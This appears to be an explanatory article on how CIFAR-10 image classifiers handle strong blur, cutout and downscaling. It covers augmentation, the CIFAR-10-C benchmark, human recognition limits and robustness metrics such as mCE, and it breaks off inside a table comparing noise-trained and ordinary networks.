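# How image classifiers cope with strong blur, cutout and downscaling, and what augmentation during training changes

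## Image classifiers, distortions and training augmentation

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, ship or truck. Convolutional neural networks, for years the standard kind, learn to do this from thousands of labelled photographs. They do very well on new photographs that resemble the training ones, but much worse when those new photographs are blurred, partly covered or shrunk, even when people can still recognise the subject.

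Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how much distortion reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Their network classified 96.3% of the undistorted test images correctly (its clean accuracy) and an average of 77.3% across 15 kinds of distortion (its distorted accuracy). The gap between the two was 19 percentage points. Accuracy varied widely by distortion. It was 94.9% when the brightness was changed and 54.3% under impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the picture.

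The most common remedy is augmentation, which means randomly changing the training images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant direction in this research.

### CIFAR-10 and the networks that classify it

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 by labelling part of a larger collection of web images that other researchers had already scaled down to 32 by 32 pixels. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks are left out of both automobile and truck. There are 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Blind guessing therefore gives 10% accuracy, and one percentage point of accuracy equals 100 test images.

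Researchers still often use CIFAR-10 because its size and complexity are manageable, according to *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026). Experiments on small images need less computation, but each pixel makes up a larger share of the image. A blur three pixels wide spans about a tenth of the width of a CIFAR image but little more than a hundredth of the width of a 224-pixel photograph, a common input size for larger networks. Results at one size may therefore not hold at the other.

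A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so a network receives it as 3,072 numbers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights and uses the same 27 at every position. The results form a map of how strongly the filter's pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, is present at each position. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

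The network in the Yin study is a Wide ResNet, a design that Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) introduced in *Wide Residual Networks*. Its first group of layers produces 160 maps of 32 by 32 positions, the second produces 320 maps of 16 by 16, and the third produces 640 maps of 8 by 8. The network then averages each of the final 640 maps, and a last layer turns those averages into ten scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

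Two networks recur in the experiments:

- **Wide ResNet** comes in several sizes, written as depth and width. WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers, each ten times as wide as in the original thin design, and 36.5 million weights; the smaller WRN-40-2 has 2.2 million.
- **ResNet-18** is the 18-layer member of the family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) presented in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They designed it for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR experiments normally use a version that shrinks the image less in its first layers.

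Both are residual networks (ResNets). A block of layers in such a network takes an input x, computes a correction F(x), and outputs F(x) + x. The shortcut that carries x past the layers makes deep networks much easier to train.

Training starts from random weights. The network scores a batch of images, a loss function turns its mistakes into one number, and an optimiser shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that number. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, give a typical schedule for both networks of 200 passes through the training set in batches of 128 images, or about 78,000 updates. The step size drops by a factor of five after passes 60, 120 and 160. To choose the settings of their own method, they set aside a tenth of the training images and did not use the test images.

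Testing is simpler than training because the weights stay fixed and the network classifies each image once. In their tests, He and colleagues used only the original 32 by 32 view of each image, with no random changes. A test of accuracy on distorted images works the same way, except that the experimenter distorts each image first.

### Distortions and adversarial perturbations

A distortion is a change to an image that leaves its class recognisable to people. Benchmark papers call it a corruption; *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines corruptions as changes in the appearance of an image that do not alter its semantic content. How strong a change may be before people fail too is a matter for experiment. Four distortions matter most here:

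- Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it.
- Square occlusion covers a square part of the image with a flat colour or some other filler.
- Downscaling reduces the number of pixels that make up the image.
- Pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again to its old size, so that blocks of pixels share one colour.

Adversarial perturbations also leave the class plain to people, and they also cause errors, but they arise differently. They are small changes, often too small to notice, and an algorithm searches for the ones that make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, express the difference in two formulas. Let f be the classifier, x an image, y its correct label, D the source of the images and C a set of distortions. Robustness to distortions is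 then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

which is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the distortions c in the set. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

which is the probability of a correct answer under the most harmful change δ whose size stays below a small budget b. The first quantity is an average and the second a worst case. A blur is the same operation whichever network comes afterwards, and it may alter nearly every pixel by a large amount. The change δ is tiny and depends on the network under attack.

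A defence against adversarial perturbations does not automatically work against distortions such as blur and fog, though the two problems overlap. Yin and colleagues tested a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which adversarial perturbations are added to the training images. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 80.2% on glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, but fell from 90.0% to 72.6% on fog. Average accuracy on distorted images rose by less than four points, which is less than half the nine points lost on clean images, where accuracy fell from 96.3% to 87.3%.

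### Augmentation and the default of flips and crops

Augmentation randomly changes the training images but keeps their labels. Some methods instead blend two images and blend their labels in the same proportion. The network receives a new version of each image on every pass, which makes it harder to memorise particular pixels. Memorising is a danger for large networks such as WRN-28-10, which has 730 weights for every CIFAR-10 training image.

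*Training wide residual networks for deployment using a single bit* (2018) notes that most CIFAR experiments augment the training images with random crops and mirroring. DeVries and Taylor add a border of four black pixels on each side, which gives a 40 by 40 image, then cut out a 32 by 32 piece at a random position and mirror it left to right with a probability of one half. The 81 possible positions and two orientations give 162 versions of each photograph, most of them shifted by a few pixels. Zagoruyko and Komodakis instead fill the border with a reflection of the image, and the single-bit study fills it with random values.

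Flips and crops are modest changes, but they have a large effect on clean accuracy. DeVries and Taylor trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet with and without them, five times each. Flips and crops cut the average test error from 10.63% to 4.72% for ResNet-18 and from 6.97% to 3.87% for the Wide ResNet. Few researchers would give that up, so they keep flips and crops as the default while testing something else.

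"No augmentation" usually means flips and crops only, which affects how to read almost every comparison in the field. Yin and colleagues call such a network "naturally trained", and all their experiments include flips and crops. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) calls it "Standard" and applies flips and crops before any other augmentation. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Baseline", but its version also includes label smoothing (training the network towards slightly less than full certainty) and averages weights from different points in training.

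Some papers do distinguish training with flips and crops from training with no augmentation. DeVries and Taylor report results with no augmentation and mark those that use the default flips and crops with a plus sign. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) defines flips and crops as separate augmentations and also combines them with more elaborate ones. A gain over a network trained with no augmentation is a different quantity from a gain over one trained with flips and crops, and it will usually look bigger.

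### CIFAR-10-C

To compare networks, researchers need the same distortions at the same strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied them by distorting the test images of existing collections. Their main dataset, ImageNet-C, is made from ImageNet and contains 15 types of distortion in four groups, each type at five levels of severity. They built CIFAR-10-C on the same plan. They also made one extra type per group, so that researchers could tune a method without using the 15 test types.

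| Group | The 15 standard types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The dataset has a distorted copy of all 10,000 test images for each distortion type at each severity, which makes 750,000 images for the standard types. The files in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) store these copies from mildest to most severe. The documentation in rbalestr-lab's *CIFAR-10-C* lists 19 types and 950,000 images because it includes the extra types.

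An average "on CIFAR-10-C" may cover different corruption types in different papers, so small differences between their results may come from the choice of types alone. The 15 types in Yin and colleagues include Gaussian blur and speckle noise, which are not among the original 15, and leave out Gaussian noise and frost. Siedel and colleagues use one symbol for the average over all types and another for the average over the original 15. Many papers also report the mean corruption error, which compares a network's errors with those of a reference network.

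Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's distortions, because they want to measure how a network copes with distortions it has not seen before, as people easily do when a photo app adds a new filter. Training on the test distortions would inflate the network's score. They permit cropping, mirroring and distortions from outside the set, such as uniform noise, and they ask anyone who does train on the benchmark's distortions to disclose it.

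Researchers differ in how strictly they apply the rule against training on the test distortions. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a ready-made mixture of image changes, and removed only its brightness and contrast operations. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues started from the same operations and removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks a random square. Training with blur to resist blur breaks the rule deliberately. This is a reasonable way to test how well a known distortion can be countered, but the score on the blur types is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles unfamiliar distortions.

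Removing Cutout went further than the list required, because square occlusion is not among CIFAR-10-C's 15 standard corruption types or its four extras. Snow and spatter hide parts of the picture, but in scattered flakes and drops. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) pointed out that ImageNet-C lacks occlusions, translations and rotations, and introduced another benchmark partly for that reason. A good score on CIFAR-10-C is therefore no evidence of how well a classifier handles covered objects, which need a separate test.

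CIFAR-10-C remains in use despite these limits. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses it to evaluate every method under several augmentation schemes, on the grounds that a result from only one can mislead.

### Gains on one distortion, losses on another

Choosing an augmentation is difficult because not every one helps with every distortion, as an experiment by Yin and colleagues shows. They trained one WRN-28-10 in the default way and another with random Gaussian noise added to the training images. Accuracies are percentages averaged over the five severities of each distortion.

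| Test images | Flips and crops | Flips, crops and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 |
| Average of 15 types | 77.3 | 82.9 |

Unsurprisingly, training with noise helps against noise in testing. The gain of almost 17 points on pixelation is less obvious, since pixelated images contain no added noise. Results improved on one of the two types of blur and worsened on the other. The second network is better by more than five points on average, but it would be the wrong choice for a camera that works in fog.

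Average accuracy has risen a great deal since then, and Siedel and colleagues reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C by combining several augmentations. That average doesn't show how much each augmentation contributed. For someone who has to deal with blur, covered objects or low resolution, it is more useful to know which change in training raises accuracy on which distortion, and how much it lowers accuracy on clean images and on the other distortions.

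## Setting distortions that are strong but still recognisable to people

Severity is the strength setting of a distortion, such as the width of a blur or of a covering square. At a high enough severity every classifier fails, because too little of the original image is left to identify its subject. Suppose a network scores 15% on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The network may be missing information that is still visible, or the blur may have removed that information. The network's score alone doesn't show which, but testing people on the same images can. If they name 85% correctly, the information is still there, and better training might teach the network to use it.

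Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a distortion destroys information. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, tested people to find out how much of a network's loss was unavoidable.

A severity range can also be too mild to show how a network copes with strong distortion, as CIFAR-10-C's is for blur and pixelation.

### The strongest settings in CIFAR-10-C

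YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted version of the benchmark's code, with separate settings for small and large images. The Gaussian blur setting is σ, the standard deviation (in pixels) of the bell-shaped curve that weights the neighbouring pixels. The pixelation setting is the shrunken side length as a fraction of the original, but the table gives that length in pixels.

| Severity | Blur σ, CIFAR-10-C | Blur σ, ImageNet-C | Pixelated side, CIFAR-10-C | Pixelated side, ImageNet-C |
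|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 30 of 32 | 134 of 224 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 28 of 32 | 112 of 224 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3 | 27 of 32 | 89 of 224 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 24 of 32 | 67 of 224 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 6 | 20 of 32 | 56 of 224 |

In the CIFAR-10-C blur, a pixel's own colour makes up about 84% of its new colour at severity 1 and 16% at severity 5, where nearly all the rest comes from pixels at most two positions away. The strongest pixelation shrinks each side of the image to about 65% of its length, so the blocks in the enlarged image are only one or two pixels wide.

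Defocus blur, which averages over a disc, starts even lower. Its first three settings have a radius of half a pixel or less, so the disc contains only the central pixel, and the only blurring comes from slight smoothing of the disc's edge. At severity 5 the disc covers three by three pixels.

At these settings, the Wide ResNet that Yin and colleagues trained with flips and crops lost more than 23 points on average under Gaussian blur, and about as much under pixelation. But the settings don't test strong distortion. Studying that on CIFAR images requires going further, perhaps to a blur of σ = 2, where a pixel keeps about 4% of its own colour, or to an 8 × 8 pixel grid, which leaves 64 colours out of 1,024. A severity number does not measure whether people can still do the task at those settings.

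### Scaling a setting to the size of the image

A blur setting in pixels means little without the width of the image. To blur the same fraction of a smaller picture, multiply the setting by the ratio of the widths:

$$\sigma_{32}=\sigma_{224}\times\frac{32}{224}=\frac{\sigma_{224}}{7}$$

A blur of 4 pixels on a 224-pixel photograph corresponds to about 0.57 pixels on a CIFAR image. Applying a 4-pixel blur to the CIFAR image would be equivalent to a 28-pixel blur on the photograph, and an experimenter might then blame the network for failing at an impossible task.

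CIFAR-10-C's strongest blur, 1 pixel, corresponds to 7 pixels at a width of 224, slightly more than ImageNet-C's maximum of 6. It is therefore mild in pixels but not relative to image width. The two blurs are still not equally hard, because a 32-pixel image has much less detail to begin with.

The same ratio applies to the side of a covering square, so a 16-pixel square hides the same share of a CIFAR image as a 112-pixel square hides of a 224-pixel one. Contrast and brightness need no conversion, because they do not depend on distance between pixels. Noise of equal strength per pixel hides far more of a small image than of a large one. This is because one pixel of the small image covers as much of the scene as 49 pixels of the large one, and averaging 49 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by seven.

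### People on 32-pixel images

People do not score 100% on CIFAR-10 even without distortion. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, asked 60 students to classify 1,000 test images each, so each image in the test set was classified by six people. The students first practised on training images and had no time limit. Their average accuracy was 93.91%, against 96.96% for a Wide ResNet. In an earlier and much smaller trial, described in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), one person scored about 94% on 400 images and attributed the errors to unfair images.

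The human score on distorted images should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 94%. A network's baseline is about three points higher, so if it only matches people on distorted images, its score has dropped more than theirs.

ImageNet-C's most severe pixelation leaves 56 by 56 blocks of colour, about three times as many as there are pixels in an undistorted 32 by 32 CIFAR image. People can name broad classes such as cat and ship from CIFAR images, so they could probably still recognise classes this different under much stronger pixelation than ImageNet-C uses.

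Human limits on distorted CIFAR-10 images come from Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They measured distortion by its visual effect, because one setting can have opposite effects on two photographs: extra brightness hides an object in a bright scene and reveals it in a dark one. Their scale is

$$\Delta_v = 1-\mathrm{VIF}$$

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates what share of the information a person could extract from the original survives in the distorted copy. The value is 0 for a change that is invisible or improves the picture, and 1 when all visual information is gone.

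For each distortion, Hu and colleagues made 1,000 distorted images and collected five answers per image. Participants saw an image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. The researchers then sorted the images by Δv, smoothed the accuracies, and used a statistical test to find where human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the original images.

| Distortion | Human limit (Δv), CIFAR-10 | Human limit (Δv), ImageNet | Range of CIFAR-10-C |
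|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.78 | 0.87 | Goes past the limit |
| Contrast | 0.63 | 0.77 | Stops short of it |
| Frost | 0.61 | 0.84 | Goes past the limit |
| JPEG compression | 0.60 | 0.94 | Stops short of it |

Some distortions in CIFAR-10-C are thus too strong and others too weak, if human ability is the standard. People may also make some of the errors that networks make under heavy frost. The limits are lower for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet on all four distortions, so a limit measured on large photographs does not apply to small ones.

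These figures are at best a rough guide for a ten-class test, because telling a car from anything else is easier than telling a cat from a dog, and a participant who guesses is right half the time. The 200-millisecond display has the opposite effect, making people seem less accurate than they are. The limits also depend on the number of answers, since a small sample can hide a real drop in accuracy.

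The CIFAR-10 part of the experiment did not include blur or pixelation. On ImageNet, people tolerated defocus blur up to a Δv of 0.98, which is nearly the whole scale and more than ImageNet-C includes. They could plausibly also tolerate more blur than CIFAR-10-C's maximum, but finding out would require testing people on 32-pixel images.

### People and networks on larger photographs

Most direct comparisons use ImageNet photographs. Dodge and Karam chose ten breeds of dog to make the classes hard to tell apart, and recruited 15 people online. They used Gaussian blur with σ from 2 to 10 pixels, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation from 40 to 200 on pixel values that normally run from 0 to 255. If the photographs were about 224 pixels wide, the blurs correspond to σ from 0.3 to 1.4 pixels on a CIFAR image.

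Participants saw each photograph first at its strongest distortion. A correct answer also counted for all milder versions, and after a wrong answer the photograph came back later in a milder form. This order stopped people from recognising a blurred picture because they had already seen it sharp. It also meant that a lucky guess, which had a one in ten chance of being right, could count at every level, but the networks went through the same procedure.

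Dodge and Karam compared people with three networks (VGG16, Inception and a 50-layer ResNet). On undistorted images, people averaged 92.9% accuracy, about the same as the networks. On blurred and noisy images, people did much better than all three, even after the networks had been trained further on the same distortion. Human accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks did worse under noise than under blur.

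The human lead was smaller in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017). According to Ho-Phuoc's summary, that experiment used eight easy object classes and showed each image for only 100 milliseconds. People still did far better than networks trained on clean images. Networks trained further on the distortion came close to human performance at most distortion levels and fell behind only at the strongest. The size of the human lead evidently depends on the task and the viewing time, so a human score from one experiment is a poor baseline for another.

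Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve kinds of degradation in their 2018 paper *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They grouped ImageNet's classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and airplane, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, and all the experiments together produced 82,880 answers under controlled laboratory conditions. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 200. The pattern limits feedback in the brain, so people rely mostly on a first pass through the visual system, which makes them more comparable to the networks, which process each image in a single pass.

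The opponents were three networks trained on ordinary photographs: ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. The size of the human advantage varied with the degradation:

- **About equal:** removing the colour, or swapping colours for their opposites.
- **People slightly better:** low contrast, scrambled phase (which displaces the patterns that make up an image) and an equalised power spectrum (which gives every image the same balance of coarse and fine patterns, namely the average over all the images).
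- **People much better:** blur, the removal of coarse structure, uniform noise, rotation, and three versions of a distortion called an eidolon, which displaces parts of the image.

The blur in this experiment had eight levels, up to σ = 40 pixels, far beyond ImageNet-C's maximum of 6. As images became more distorted, the networks also gave more of their answers to a few categories, while people spread theirs almost evenly over all 16. Networks trained on a particular distortion did better than people on it, but this is little evidence of how well networks handle distortions they weren't trained on.

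By 2021 the best networks had caught up with people on average. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered images. Twelve sets repeated the earlier degradations, and the other five included sketches, silhouettes and images in the style of a painting. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets.

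Two models, Noisy Student and a large vision transformer, had a higher average than the human observers. Noisy Student is a convolutional network trained with 300 million images. The vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, was trained on 14 million. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with captions, averaged just below the human observers. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's million or so photographs averaged well below the human observers. These networks are much closer to the ones in CIFAR experiments.

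This comparison again showed each image for 200 milliseconds, so the models beat people who had only a glance, and people given several seconds might do better. The short display matters less for choosing a severity, because if people can name the object after a glance, the image certainly contains enough information to identify it, though it may also do so when they can't.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, got a less favourable result for machines. They tested 7,718 people online on 14 distortions and collected about 70,000 answers on distorted images. They spread the severities over the whole Δv scale, from an intact image to one with no visual information left, and weighted every part of the scale equally in the average.

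No model matched human accuracy over the whole range of any distortion, and the gap was largest for blur. For median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, a standard 50-layer ResNet averaged 53% accuracy. This is 63.5% of the human average on Shen and colleagues' index, so the human average was about 84%. The gap was smaller for Gaussian noise, where the three strongest models, including the large vision transformer DINOv2, outperformed people once Δv exceeded 0.85.

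These two studies are compatible. Geirhos and colleagues averaged over many kinds of alteration, so a large lead on one could make up for a deficit on another, while Shen and colleagues tested whether a model kept up with people at every strength of each distortion. Shen and colleagues' choice of severities also mattered, because by their count ImageNet-C covers only 56% of the Δv scale for Gaussian blur and 33% for motion blur. The benchmark omits the mildest and strongest Gaussian blur, and blur is the distortion for which the evidence that people outperform models is most consistent.

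People and networks with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalysed the answers from the 2018 experiment and looked for lopsided confusions, such as cats being mistaken for dogs more often than dogs for cats. People showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs and networks in only 54%, but the average imbalance was more than three times as large in the networks. Fifteen newer models, including vision transformers, were also more lopsided than people on the study's overall measure. If people and a network both score 80%, they may well fail on different images, so it is worth recording human answers image by image to check whether people recognised the pictures that the network got wrong.

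### Extreme transformations

Some distortions are so strong that people can no longer classify the images but networks still can. In *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022) rearranged the pixels of 320-pixel photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They showed the results to 32 people with no time limit and trained networks separately on each transformation.

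When each pixel had a 50% chance of moving to a random place, people named every object correctly, and a 50-layer ResNet scored 83.9%, close to its 86.2% on intact photographs. At 80%, people were still ahead. When every pixel moved, the picture looked like random noise and people could only guess, but the 50-layer and 101-layer ResNets scored 47% and 49%. Shuffling pixels preserves the overall mix of colours, and a network can learn, for example, that a lot of green makes one class more likely than another. People saw only three images per setting, so their exact scores are uncertain, but the gap when every pixel moved is too large to be due to chance.

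In an earlier experiment, reported in *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations*, Crowder and Malik (2022) shuffled CIFAR-100 images and enlarged them to 128 pixels for human viewers. CIFAR-100 images are as small as those of CIFAR-10 but come in 100 classes. When the image was cut into four blocks and the blocks were rearranged, the human participants made no errors, while the networks stayed below 50% accuracy. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the only two participants were the researchers themselves and they chose from five options per image.

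Networks can also learn to classify heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) trained a network on images reduced to four coloured squares, one for each quarter of the picture. The network was right 31% of the time, about three times the rate expected from guessing. There is no human score for comparison, but people probably could not recognise a frog or a truck in four coloured squares.

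The upper limit on distortion strength has to be set from human answers, because a network can score above chance on images that people no longer recognise. Once people can only guess, the change no longer counts as a distortion in the sense used here, and a higher network score on it may only mean that the network has learned to rely on average colour.

### A procedure for choosing the range

The following procedure adapts these designs to a ten-class test on 32-pixel images. The numbers are suggestions.

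1. **Fix a wide range of candidate settings.** For blur, σ = 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 pixels would do, and for pixelation, sides of 24, 16, 12, 8, 6 and 4 pixels. The strongest setting should be one at which people fail, because otherwise their limit remains unknown. Settings from a study of larger photographs need scaling first.

2. **Choose the images.** Draw 200 test images per setting at random, with 20 from each class, and add 200 undistorted ones. No participant should see the same photograph twice, in any version, since memory of a clear copy helps with a blurred one.

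3. **Collect human answers.** Let people practise on undistorted training images, then ask them to choose one of the ten classes, with no "don't know" option. Give them as much time as they want, because the question is whether the information is there at all. Enlarge every image in the same way. The undistorted images provide the baseline and expose careless participants, such as the one whom Dodge and Karam excluded for scoring 8%.

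4. **Drop the settings at which people fail.** Decide beforehand what counts as failure, for example an accuracy below 80%. With 200 images, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a setting close to the line needs more images. Extra answers on the same images help less, because the choice of images is itself a source of error.

5. **Test the network on the same images.** Report its accuracy next to the human score at each setting that remains. The dropped settings can stay in the results if they are clearly marked as beyond human ability.

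With three people per image, testing six settings of one distortion requires 3,600 answers. At six seconds each, the median time that Dodge and Karam recorded on undistorted images, that takes six hours in total, divided among the participants. One set of answers might serve for five types of blur, because Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the human accuracy curves for Gaussian, defocus, glass, median and plain averaging blur at equal Δv. Motion blur was different, so it needs its own test.

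## Scoring the gap between clean and distorted accuracy

Testing a network on 15 distortions at five severities gives 75 accuracies, plus one for clean images. That is too many to compare at a glance, so researchers reduce them to one or two scores. Which network ranks best can depend on the score. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the network with the smallest gap between clean and distorted accuracy also had the lowest clean accuracy.

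### Accuracy by severity and average accuracy

Let $A_{c,s}$ be a network's accuracy on distortion c at severity s, and K the number of distortion types. The average distorted accuracy and the gap are then

$$\bar A=\frac{1}{5K}\sum_{c}\sum_{s=1}^{5}A_{c,s},\qquad \text{gap}=A_{\text{clean}}-\bar A$$

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports accuracy by severity for a WRN-28-10 trained on clean images. Averaged over the 15 standard types, accuracy was 86.9% at severity 1, 81.3% at severity 2, 74.9% at severity 3, 67.6% at severity 4 and 56.5% at severity 5. The overall average of 73.5% is close to the severity 3 result but 17 points above the severity 5 result. Each increase in severity also lowered accuracy by more than the previous one, from under six points between the first two levels to 11 between the last two.

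The average can also count the same ability more than once, because some types of distortion overlap. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* defines two distortions as overlapping when networks that cope well with one tend to cope well with the other. Five of the 15 types that Yin and colleagues use are blurs, so a remedy that works on all blurs improves a third of the scores in the average.

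### Mean corruption error

A plain average gives ten points on fog the same weight as ten points on impulse noise, although fog is much easier for an ordinary network. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each error with that of a reference network. If E is the error (100% minus accuracy), the corruption error on distortion c and its mean over all types are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

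A lower mCE is better, and the reference network scores 100%. For ImageNet-C the reference is AlexNet, an early convolutional network that misclassifies 43.5% of clean ImageNet photographs. A 50-layer ResNet (ResNet-50) has an mCE of 76.7%.

Much of that improvement could come from better accuracy in general, since the ResNet-50 misclassifies only 23.9% of clean photographs. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error first:

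$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{c,s}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}-E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The mean of these ratios is the relative mCE. The ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, so distortion raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two designs. Other designs did better, such as DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the output of many earlier ones. Its clean error (25.6%) is slightly higher than the ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%) are lower.

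The choice of reference network can change which of two networks has the lower mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless write that any reference will do, even a network that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is the average error. For CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues use their own ordinary network as the reference, so an mCE from their paper is not comparable with one from a paper that uses a different reference.

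### Six networks in one experiment

Yin and colleagues tested an ordinary WRN-28-10 trained with only flips and crops, versions trained with noise, adversarial perturbations or AutoAugment, and two networks with a fixed filter in front of them. One had a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, and the other had a high-pass filter, which removes the broadest patterns. For the noise-trained network, they drew the noise's standard deviation at random between 0 and 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

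The relative mCE in the table follows from the accuracies that Yin and colleagues published, and the gaps were calculated before rounding.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average distorted accuracy | Gap | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise-trained | 93.7 | 82.9 | 10.8 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3 | 81.0 | 6.3 | 1.08 | 0.44 |
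| Low-pass filter | 92.4 | 83.0 | 9.4 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| High-pass filter | 93.8 | 67.5 | 26.2 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 86.1 | 10.8 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

AutoAugment has the best clean accuracy, average accuracy on distorted images and mCE, but the adversarially trained network has the smallest gap and the lowest relative mCE. Both of these scores improve if clean accuracy falls while distorted accuracy stays the same, and a network that guessed at random would have a gap of zero. Clean accuracy should therefore appear next to either score.

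The adversarially trained network also shows that the choice of reference can change the ranking. Its average accuracy is almost four points higher than the ordinary network's, so it would have the better mCE if the reference were always wrong, but it has the worse mCE when the ordinary network is the reference.

Another weakness of relative mCE is that it can divide by very small numbers. When brightness changes, the ordinary network loses only 1.3 points and the low-pass network loses 2.4. The difference has little practical importance, but it gives the low-pass network a relative error of 1.8 on brightness.

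### Why noise training barely changes the mCE

Noise training cut the total number of errors on distorted images by a quarter, but the mCE fell by only 2%. The results for individual distortions show why. The last column gives the noise-trained network's error divided by the ordinary network's, so a value above 1 means that noise training increased the error.

| Distortion | Ordinary accuracy | Noise-trained accuracy | Ratio of errors |
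|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 2.80 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 2.42 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 1.49 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 1.19 |
| Elastic stretching | 86.0 | 84.3 | 1.12 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 1.06 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | 0.94 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 88.4 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 0.77 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 0.46 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 0.45 |
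| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 0.37 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 91.7 | 0.28 |
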